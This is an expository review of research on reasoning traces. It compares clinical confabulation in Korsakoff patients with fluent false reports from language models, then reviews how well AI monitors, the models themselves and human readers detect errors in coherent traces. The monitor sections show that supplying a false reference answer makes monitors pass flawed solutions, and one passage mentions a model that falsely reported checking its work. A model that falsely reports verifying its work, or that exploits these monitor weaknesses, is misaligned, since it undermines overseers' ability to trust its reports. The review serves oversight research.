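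Training on traces with all the reasoning steps shuffled gave no benefit, with accuracy at 56.1%, even though each step was still readable. Order mattered much less when GPT-oss-120B only had to extract an answer from a finished trace. A model may need to see steps in a sensible order to learn how to reason, even if it can find an answer in a jumbled trace. However, *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written traces with wrong answers can work better than training on correct traces written by people.

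In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further by training some models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. For some models, the team swapped the logs between mazes, so each maze appeared with the log from a different one.

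On new mazes of the same type, models trained without logs found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for models trained with correct logs and 83.3% for models trained with swapped logs. None of the logs that the swapped-log models wrote was a valid search of the maze they were solving.

Irrelevant text therefore helped as much as relevant text. The extra tokens, whatever they contain, might help by giving a model more computation before it answers. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens had this effect. The benefit may also depend on consistent training data, since swapping only a small share of the logs lowered accuracy.

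These maze models had about 380 million parameters and wrote formal logs, so the results may not apply to large models that reason in English. But *State over Tokens* (2025), an overview of research on reasoning text, cites several studies in which language models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered accurately.

Further training can also make a nonsensical trace less useful as a warning. Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned from correct logs of another type of maze. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers that came with an invalid log also rose, from 18.9% to 56.6%. Using an invalid log as the warning sign would have raised a false alarm for each of those answers.

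## What does clinical confabulation show about fluent false reports?

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes patient C, a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. At a London hospital in the early 2000s, he told the staff that he was 42, that the year was 1976, that Margaret Thatcher was Prime Minister and that Richard Nixon was US President. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days. He also said that his brother had emigrated, although the brother was visiting him every week.

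C could still reason fairly well. His IQ was 90, compared with an estimated 101 before his illness. In a test about his own life, he got full marks for facts from childhood and none for recent ones. Some of his false statements had once been true. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had last done that job about 30 years earlier.

C was confabulating, meaning he made false reports without intending to deceive and without knowing they were false. Confabulation resembles coherent failure in a reasoning model, since both involve orderly but wrong statements. Clinicians have studied confabulation for more than a century and have had to find ways to detect it that don't rely on how the patient sounds.

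### Four forms of confabulation

Confabulation is typical of Korsakoff's syndrome, the severe memory disorder that C had. The syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. Confabulation also occurs after head injuries, brain infections and burst blood vessels at the front of the brain, and in Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) count more than 20 brain areas where damage has led to confabulation.

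*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) distinguishes four forms of confabulation. The examples in this table come from that paper, *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996), *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012), and *Stranger than Fiction*.

| Form | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, or simple provoked confabulation | The patient adds false items in a memory test | A woman recalling a list of words adds items from other tests, some of them taken days before |
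| Momentary | The patient says something false in conversation or in answer to a question | Henry, who has been married for 30 years, says that he has been married for four months |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | The patient acts on the false belief and is confused about time, place or situation | A retired psychiatrist, in hospital as a patient, keeps leaving therapy sessions to see patients of her own |
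| Fantastic | The story is bizarre or impossible | A man says that armed soldiers landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he is a spy |

Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation is not just a more severe version of intrusions, the false words that people add in a memory test. Schnider and colleagues studied 16 patients with severe amnesia, six of whom had acted on their false beliefs. Two of these six added no more false words than healthy people do. Three of the five patients who added the most had never acted on a false belief. Nahum and colleagues tested 29 patients and found that the number of intrusions was also unrelated to the other forms of confabulation.

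### Most false reports sound ordinary

In one study that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, fantastic confabulations, which are bizarre or implausible stories, accounted for less than 5% of all confabulations. A listener who used strangeness as a warning sign would therefore miss more than 95% of them.

A doctor asked two patients how their illnesses had begun. One said she had a sore throat and couldn't swallow, so she stayed home from school and her mother called the doctor. The other said she woke up with a bad headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. Nothing in either answer shows which is false. The false one came from the first patient, who was 67 and had Korsakoff's syndrome. The second patient was 33 and was describing the start of her meningitis.

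Another of their patients, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital only to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

Some other disorders disrupt the speech itself. People with Wernicke's aphasia, which often follows damage to the left temporal lobe, speak fluently but use wrong or invented words. In formal thought disorder, which can occur in schizophrenia and mania, the connections between ideas break down, and an answer may drift from topic to topic without reaching a point. A listener can notice either problem without knowing anything about the speaker's life.

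Disordered speech is weak evidence that the speaker's memories are false. Someone with aphasia may remember their morning well but be unable to find the words to describe it. Similarly, a reasoning model can reach the right answer through an unreadable trace.

### Do patients fill gaps in their memory?

One common explanation for confabulation is that patients invent answers to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. If so, they should also invent answers to questions that nobody could answer. Schnider and colleagues tested this by mixing 15 questions about real people, places and words with 15 about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?"

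Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions. Amnesic patients who did not act on false beliefs averaged 1.1, and those who did averaged 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant, but only five patients in the last group took the test. Two of them answered more fake questions than any healthy person, and two answered none. The result counts against gap-filling as a general cause of confabulation but can't rule it out in particular patients.

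Researchers have also asked patients real questions that almost anyone would answer with "I don't know", such as what they did on 13 March 1985. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, patients who confabulate about other things usually say they don't know. Nahum and colleagues found false answers to such questions so rare that they did not analyse them separately. These findings are hard to explain if patients invent an answer whenever they have none.

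There are exceptions. On questions of this kind about personal events, C gave 5 false answers and another patient with severe confabulation scored 7.5, while healthy people averaged 2. But a patient with frontal brain damage whom Kopelman classed as non-confabulating also scored 5, so a high score may reflect frontal damage more than confabulation.

The best evidence for gap-filling comes from Nahum and colleagues, who gave patients both the fake questions and a standard set of questions about their lives and general knowledge. Patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers to the standard ones, with a correlation of 0.69. But this result depends heavily on the man with the spy story, who scored highest on both. Among the other 14 patients who took both tests, the correlation recalculated from their individual scores is only 0.30.

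A related explanation is that patients invent a past or present more pleasant than the real one. Confabulations are often positive, and wishes may influence the content of some. But wishes can't be the general cause, because some patients report distressing events that never happened. Nahum and colleagues describe a man who believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both visiting him regularly.

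### Do patients fail to search and check?

Remembering can take deliberate effort. A person asked about last Tuesday may have to search for clues and reject memories that don't fit. Moscovitch and colleagues argue that this process, which they call strategic retrieval, fails in confabulation, so patients accept the first memory that comes to mind.

In support of this view, Nahum and colleagues cite experiments in which confabulating patients got more details wrong than others when they recounted fairy tales, Bible stories or events from their own lives. Confusion about when something happened can't easily explain the errors in the fairy tales and Bible stories, because these aren't events from the patient's own past.

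Dalla Barba and La Corte object that the theory treats part of the frontal lobe like a small person inside the head who inspects each memory and decides whether it is true. They say the theory does not explain how that part of the brain could tell which memories are true.

Searching harder might produce more false memories. Schnider and colleagues found that patients who added more false words to a list also remembered more of the real ones after a delay, with a correlation of 0.76. They suggested that a wide search through a damaged memory brings up both. If so, a patient who gave fewer false answers might only be trying less hard to remember. But Nahum and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) in their larger group, so the effect may not be real.

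According to a broader theory, confabulation results from amnesia combined with executive impairment, meaning difficulty with planning, switching between tasks and controlling responses. Nahum and colleagues gave patients a test in which they first joined items in a simple order and then alternated between two sequences. The extra time patients needed for the second part correlated closely with the number of false answers they gave on the standard questionnaire (0.86). The man with the spy story may have inflated this correlation too, because he took 405 seconds on the second part, longer than 99% of healthy people.

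Executive impairment is a weaker explanation of why some patients act on false beliefs. Schnider and colleagues compared such patients with others whose amnesia was equally severe and found no difference on tests of verbal fluency, design fluency or ignoring distracting information. Dalla Barba and La Corte add that some patients confabulate without executive impairment, and others have the impairment but don't confabulate.

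### Do patients mistake the past for the present?

Many of C's false reports described his life as it had been decades earlier. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that confabulating patients still have a sense of their own past, present and future, but it no longer works properly. When patients can't recall a particular event, they report a habit instead. Someone who has spent weeks in hospital may say, when asked about yesterday, that he went to work and had dinner at home as usual.

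Dalla Barba and La Corte cite an experiment by Serra and colleagues in which patients saw some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to judge they had seen the repeated items only once, but other amnesic patients did not. This supports the idea that confabulating patients mistake a habit for a single event. That idea doesn't easily explain MG's story, because there is no evidence that he had ever accompanied a friend to a neurology ward. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no suitable habit is available, the brain may construct the most plausible explanation of the present situation.

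Dalla Barba and La Corte's theory also predicts that complete destruction of the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for forming new memories, on both sides should cause amnesia without confabulation, because the patient would lose all sense of personal time. A review of 79 cases of confabulation found no hippocampal damage in any of them. Schnider disagrees, reporting that some patients confabulate despite very extensive damage there. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the damage in these patients was not complete, so a case of confabulation after total destruction on both sides could settle the question.

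### A filter for what belongs to the present

Schnider's theory is that a filter in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, normally marks memories and thoughts that have nothing to do with the present. If the filter fails, an old memory feels as relevant as a current one, and the patient may act on it.

His test has two runs, about an hour apart in the original version. In each run, patients see a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and must say whether they have already seen each one in that run. The first run requires only a sense of familiarity. In the second run, every picture is familiar, so patients have to disregard what they saw an hour ago. If H is the number of repeated pictures they correctly recognise in a run and F is the number of first appearances they wrongly call repeats, then

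score = F₂/H₂ − F₁/H₁.

Suppose a patient has 36 correct responses and 4 false ones in the first run, then 32 correct and 20 false in the second. The score is 20/32 − 4/36, or about 0.51. Earlier studies found that healthy people and amnesic patients who did not act on false beliefs scored below 0.3.

In the 1996 study, every patient who acted on false beliefs and took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the ten patients who acted on false beliefs averaged 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the others.

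The same ten patients also struggled with a task that required them to abandon an expectation. They had to predict which of two faces would have a black disc on its nose. The disc normally stayed on the same face but occasionally switched. Even before a switch, the ten differed from the other patients in how often they abandoned the right face for no reason. The difference was much clearer after a switch, when the ten chose the old face again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. In everyday life, the retired psychiatrist kept leaving to look for the patients she expected, even though she never found them.

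A rule that combined this error rate with a measure of delayed recall identified all ten patients who acted on false beliefs and correctly classified 89% of the others. The team fitted the rule to the same patients, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

The theory might also explain why patients feel so certain. In recordings of healthy people's brain activity, the filter's signal appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture is shown, before the person consciously recognises it. If the signal never comes, nothing makes the patient doubt the memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte question whether the brain could check a memory such as last night's dinner so quickly. They also point out that the test covers events less than an hour apart, while patients confuse events separated by many years.

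Schnider claims only to explain why patients confuse a past reality with the present. He thinks most patients who say false things in conversation do not have a faulty filter. Only a minority of people with the typical brain damage go on to act on false beliefs for long. The evidence for a filtering failure in that minority is strong, though it comes largely from one research team and small samples. No theory explains all four forms of confabulation well, and they probably have different causes.

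### How clinicians detect it

Asking a patient to defend a false report often produces another one. When someone asked Henry how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, though they were his biological children. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a 77-year-old woman who talked about journeys she had never made. When doctors asked why she had no photographs of the journeys, she gave a plausible answer.

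Clinicians therefore compare what patients say with medical records and with what relatives know. This is how the staff knew that C's brother had not emigrated. Contradictions within a patient's account can sometimes reveal a false report too, but often only someone with outside knowledge can see them. For example, C's statements about 1976 could not all be true, because Nixon left office in 1974 and Thatcher did not become Prime Minister until 1979.

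Many researchers check more systematically with Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, a set of questions about the patient's past, present situation, plans and general knowledge. Some of the questions should get the reply "I don't know". Someone who knows the patient's life has to supply many of the correct answers.

The battery can miss serious cases. Belli and colleagues' second patient was an office worker in his late fifties with Alzheimer's disease. He told doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could be with her lover. Almost three years later, he answered all 165 questions in the battery correctly, though relatives said he was still making false claims. The 77-year-old woman gave only five false answers.

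His case also shows that the record can be hard to interpret. His wife filed for divorce soon after his symptoms began. He accused his sister of stealing from his house, but she regularly did housework there and may have moved things. The team considered whether he had delusions rather than confabulations, but thought this less likely, partly because his beliefs had some basis in fact.

A memory test can miss confabulation that shows in a patient's behaviour. The patient with the most severe spontaneous confabulation in the 1996 study, a 58-year-old woman, added no false words in a memory test. But one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her little boy, although all her children were adults.

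### Can patients learn to doubt their answers?

If patients can't check their memories at all, feedback about their mistakes should do little good. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, tested a treatment on 20 patients in Granada, Spain, who had all been confabulating for at least three months.

Ten patients received nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, they learned 12 items, such as words, news stories or photographs from their own lives, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through every answer, showing the original material again so that the patient could see each mistake. She also told patients that it was better not to answer than to guess. The other ten waited three weeks without treatment. The table gives average scores on tests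 with different material and no feedback.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The treated patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before, so their improvement did not come from staying silent more often. Among answers that were either correct or confabulated, the correct share rose from 42% to 84%. All ten patients had acted on false beliefs before treatment, and only one still did afterwards, no more than once a week. Five patients from the waiting group later had the treatment and also improved.

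After treatment, the patients still had poor recall on standard memory tests. The team concluded that they had kept some ability to check their memories but had not been using it. This seems plausible given how quickly they improved, and it fits theories of failed checking better than the view that the injury destroyed that ability.

However, the trial was small, and the team did not assign patients at random. It first assigned them in sequence, then put people from the city in the waiting group and people from elsewhere in the treatment group. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the waiting patients received no alternative treatment, so extra attention could explain part of the effect. The team also analysed the results from six patients per group before deciding to recruit more. The gap between the groups is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully, but a randomised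 trial with an active comparison treatment would be much stronger evidence.

### False explanations from people with healthy memories

People with no memory disorder can also give sincere but false reports, especially about why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

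When the researchers asked for reasons, people mentioned features such as the knit, sheerness and elasticity. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* reports that they denied being influenced by position. The stockings were identical, so a better knit cannot have been the real reason for anyone's choice.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux reported a more dramatic case in 1978. Their patient, P.S., had undergone surgery that cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. Asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen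 the snow, so it explained the shovel in terms of the chicken.

In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately on only 13% of these trials, or 26% when the team included those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many of the others explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

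In all three experiments, the researchers could recognise the false explanations because they had arranged the true causes themselves. The explanations alone sounded reasonable.

Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are confabulation in the clinical sense. Under William Hirstein's definition, a person confabulates only if they would have known the claim was poorly grounded had their brain been working properly. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects that this would exclude the shoppers, whose brains were healthy but who could not observe what had caused their choice. If the word applies to them too, a person can sincerely give a false explanation without anything having gone wrong in them.

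### What the word means for language models

Researchers use "confabulation" in different senses when writing about language models. The 2024 *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* from NIST, the US standards agency, applies it to false content that a system presents confidently, which is roughly what most people mean by "hallucination". Some writers prefer "confabulation" because a hallucination is a false perception, and a model that invents a reference has not perceived anything.

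Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used a narrower definition in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it may change with something irrelevant such as the random seed. Researchers can therefore look for confabulations by asking a model the same question repeatedly. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

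A patient's confabulations can change over time or stay the same from day to day. C first named Nixon as President and later named Carter, but the retired psychiatrist believed for a long time that she was working at the clinic. Farquhar's sense of the term, by contrast, excludes a language model that gives the same false answer every time.

The comparison holds best for what an observer can and can't detect. Patients and models can both produce false reports that are fluent, plausible and consistent with what usually happens, and both may answer further questions with more false statements. The model that used the number 6 twice in a Countdown puzzle, for instance, went on to report a false check of its work. A reader could find the error by comparing the trace with the numbers in the puzzle, as a clinician could compare a patient's account with the medical record.

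The comparison is much weaker as an explanation of what causes false reports. C had lived through the events he misplaced in time, and damage to particular parts of his brain had disrupted his memory of them. A language model has no such personal past, and nobody has shown that its false statements result from anything like a failed orbitofrontal filter or a habit mistaken for a single event.

Even the definition is hard to apply to a model. Doctors rely partly on patients' behaviour, such as packing a suitcase to go home, to infer that they believe what they say. A false statement from a model does not show that the model has no internal information that the statement is false. A high probability for an answer may also not be equivalent to the certainty that patients feel. A model may leave something that changed its answer out of its explanation. Whether this resembles what the shoppers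 did depends on what information the model had when it wrote the explanation.

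## Can a reader find the error in a coherent trace?

An error in a reasoning trace is often in the text itself, whereas clinicians usually need outside records to catch a false report. A reader can identify a false step in a calculation, for example, without knowing the right answer. But these errors can be hard to find. On difficult physics problems, expert readers often disagreed about where an argument first went wrong, and most AI monitors were only modestly better than chance at judging whether it went wrong at all.

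### Labelling the first false step

Those results come from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. The team planted no errors in the 237 solutions, so all the mistakes were the models' own. The solutions were written for a reader and are probably tidier than the raw traces behind them, so they suit a test of coherent failure.

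One label recorded whether each solution's final answer was right, and a second gave the first step that stated something false. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way did, even if the model corrected it later. If a model misreads a height of R as 2R in step 2, then makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines its wrong answer, the second label is step 2. The labeller therefore doesn't have to decide which mistake mattered most.

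Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against those labels and produced its own, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases, and on whether the solution contained any error in 79.3%. When both named a false step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

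By the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step in the working.

In a pilot study, six people also rated the coherence of 18 solutions. They gave the same rating in 95 of 103 judgements (92.2%), so the rating carried almost no information and the team dropped it. If errors were as common in the pilot as in the main set, where 45% of solutions had one, a warning based on the other 8 judgements could have caught at most about 17% of the flawed cases, even if it never raised a false alarm.

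### Monitors without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues then used eight models as monitors. Each model read the question and the whole solution, and reported whether any step was false and, if so, which false step came first.

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
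| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall only because it flagged nearly everything. Fable 5 was much more useful, and about 94% of its warnings on these solutions were right. If only 5% of solutions were flawed, about half of its warnings would be false, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate. A monitor with the average recall and false-alarm rate of the eight monitors would then be wrong in more than nine in ten of its warnings.

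The monitors noticed errors more often than they located them. On average, they named the exact first false step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions. They missed the error entirely in about 38%, and in the rest they flagged a step that was too early or too late. Disputed labels explain part of the low rate of exact matches. On the 19 solutions where the physicists and the AI labellers all chose the same step as the final label, the monitors found it 38.2% of the time, but these solutions may also have had the clearest errors.

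Monitoring is harder still when the monitor has to stop a model before it finishes. When monitors saw the solution one step at a time, with later steps hidden, their average balanced accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 63.7% for whole solutions. They found the exact step in only 19.6% of flawed cases. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the scoring, because one mistaken flag on any step counted as a false alarm for the whole solution.

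### What the right answer adds

Test designers have the correct answer and often give it to the monitors. Yeadon and colleagues measured how much this helps. They gave the monitors the reference answer, told them it was correct, and warned them that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. The table gives averages over the eight monitors, with the middle two rows calculated from the paper's other figures.

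| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Wrong-answer solutions flagged | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right answers with a false step flagged | about 52% | about 44% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| Exact first false step found | 26.1% | 37.9% |

Nearly all the extra detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where a monitor can detect an error by comparing the solution's final number with the correct one. Given the correct answer, even Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of these solutions, close to Fable 5's 98.8%. Without it, Qwen3-32B had been barely better than guessing.

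A program that compared only the final answers would catch all 83 wrong-answer solutions, miss the other 24 flawed ones and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8%, higher than the monitors' average. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can check an argument.

Giving the monitors the reference answer did not detectably help them catch solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. The share of these solutions they flagged fell by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0, so there may have been no real change. Among all solutions with right answers, the monitors' balanced accuracy at telling sound from flawed went from 58.6% to 59.7%. They had mostly become more willing to accept any solution whose answer matched the reference.

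That shift is reasonable up to a point, because a matching answer is evidence that the working is sound. About 45% of all the solutions were flawed, compared with 16% (24 of 154) of those with right answers. But a matching answer doesn't help a reader find those 24, which is part of what a monitor of reasoning is for.

### The 24 right answers with false steps

This group is small, and its labels are the least certain in the study. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels. The labellers also knew the reference answers, which may have made it easier to overlook subtle errors in solutions with correct answers.

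Most of the errors also had little effect on the answer. Eight were in an abandoned line of thought or were repaired before the end. Seven were side remarks that the answer did not need, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the result. In one of these slips, the same wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out.

Only two solutions reached the right answer through a bad argument. One question was about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes several properties of the instrument, including a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a certain series lie below 14. The model treated the values above zero as identical pairs. The relevant two are actually about 11.79 and 11.85,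 but both are below 14, so the count was right.

A false remark in otherwise sound reasoning is a much milder problem than an argument that fails. The results for this group mostly concern false remarks. Only two cases involve failed arguments that still reach the right answer, too few to estimate how well monitors catch them.

### When the supplied answer is wrong

The comparisons so far involve different solutions, which may differ in other ways. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept the solution fixed and changed only the answer they gave the monitors. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was known to be correct.

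The flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the monitors had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. Even the two strongest monitors flagged fewer of these solutions than they had without an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%, and Fable 5's fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

The false answer also made monitors miss errors they had found without it. In 177 cases, a monitor identified the exact first false step when given no answer. The monitor passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the matching false answer, compared with only 2 when given the true answer.

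The reverse test paired each of 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Telling monitors that the wrong answer was correct raised flagging by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors blamed a step in the middle of the working instead of reporting only that the final answer did not match. The study had labelled those steps sound. A monitor's objection to a specific step is therefore not proof that it found the fault by reading the argument.

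This experiment measures how much monitors depend on the answer they receive. That dependence may be sensible when the answers are reliable, but some are not. Of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. A model that repeated such an answer would look right to a monitor using the published key. Outside a test there is usually no key, so an operator might use agreement between several runs instead. If the runs agree on a wrong answer, giving the monitor that answer could well make it less likely to notice the error.

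### Do models notice their own errors as they write?

A model might have more information about its own steps than an outside monitor has, so some systems ask it to rate its confidence after every step and to go back when the rating drops. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether the rating drops when a step is wrong. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters worked through mathematics problems and, after each step, rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far as percentages. Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the correct solution but not the ratings, located the first error in each attempt. A blind check of 30 attempts by hand found that it had chosen the right step in 28.

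The analysis covers 2,017 flawed attempts at problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes did not. Average confidence in the step with the first error was between 95.3% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence in the solution so far fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. For Llama, this confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable sound steps.

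To measure how well the ratings separated good steps from bad ones, Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution. Without this restriction, guessing that later steps are worse gives an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, because every step after the first error counts as off track. Among steps at the same position, confidence in the solution so far had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561.

Theron's result seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Devic and colleagues that a model's stated confidence was about as informative as trace length. The difference may come from question difficulty, which varied in their test, while Theron used only problems of middling difficulty for each model. His models were also small, and none was a reasoning model, so his result may not carry over to models that learned to check their work through reinforcement learning.

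The ratings did affect what the models wrote next. Theron cut flawed attempts just after the first error, replaced the model's ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same with sound attempts, cutting them at matching positions. The table shows how often the continuation ended in a correct answer.

| Model | Flawed, rated 95% | Flawed, rated 10% | Sound, rated 95% | Sound, rated 10% |
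|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating helped every model recover from an error, even though it didn't indicate what the error was. Telling models to re-examine earlier steps whenever the rating fell below 50% raised the recovery rate further, to 38.5% for Phi-4. But low ratings also led models to abandon sound attempts, and with the added instruction they lowered Llama's success rate on those attempts by 22.8 points.

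Whether inserting doubt is worthwhile depends on how often the warning that triggers it is right. Suppose doubt raises the success rate by g points after a real error and lowers it by l points after a sound step. With precision p, the change breaks even when pg = (1 − p)l, so

p = l / (g + l).

For Llama without the extra instruction, the threshold is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. Across the models and instructions, it ranged from about 21% to 81%. In the physics study, when monitors weren't given the answer, only about a quarter of their flags pointed to the true first false step. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a monitor with that precision would do more harm than good in most of Theron's settings.

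### What people catch

People can find errors in an orderly trace when it is short and the problem is not too hard for them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions. Most solutions were about four steps long, and the team had planted a single error in some of them. With plain step-by-step text, readers identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and flagged 7.7% of the sound solutions.

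More structure did not help readers find errors. When the model set out a plan and then carried it out, readers found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound solutions, yet more people preferred this format than any other. Each person judged each format once, so only a few judgements account for the difference in false alarms. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own, because each one is a distinct slip in an otherwise correct solution.

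Readers do much worse on problems they can't solve. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
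|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's figures, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. This is more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they make people accept answers whether or not they are right. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so most differences in the table could be due to chance. It does seem clear that traces gave little protection against error, since people who saw one still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

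Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, which is a rough test of whether readers sense that something is off. Their figures imply that 56% of the traces people called unhelpful ended in a wrong answer, compared with 45% of those they called helpful. Treating "unhelpful" as a warning sign would have caught about 49% of the wrong answers and falsely flagged about 38% of the right ones. People rated the one-sided arguments most helpful, although a different model had written them after the AI had answered.

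Other experiments also suggest that explanations can make errors harder to reject. In an exploratory analysis from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when given explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 13 cases in which ChatGPT, which explained its answers by default, gave a wrong first answer. In 9 of them, the person's final answer was the same wrong one.

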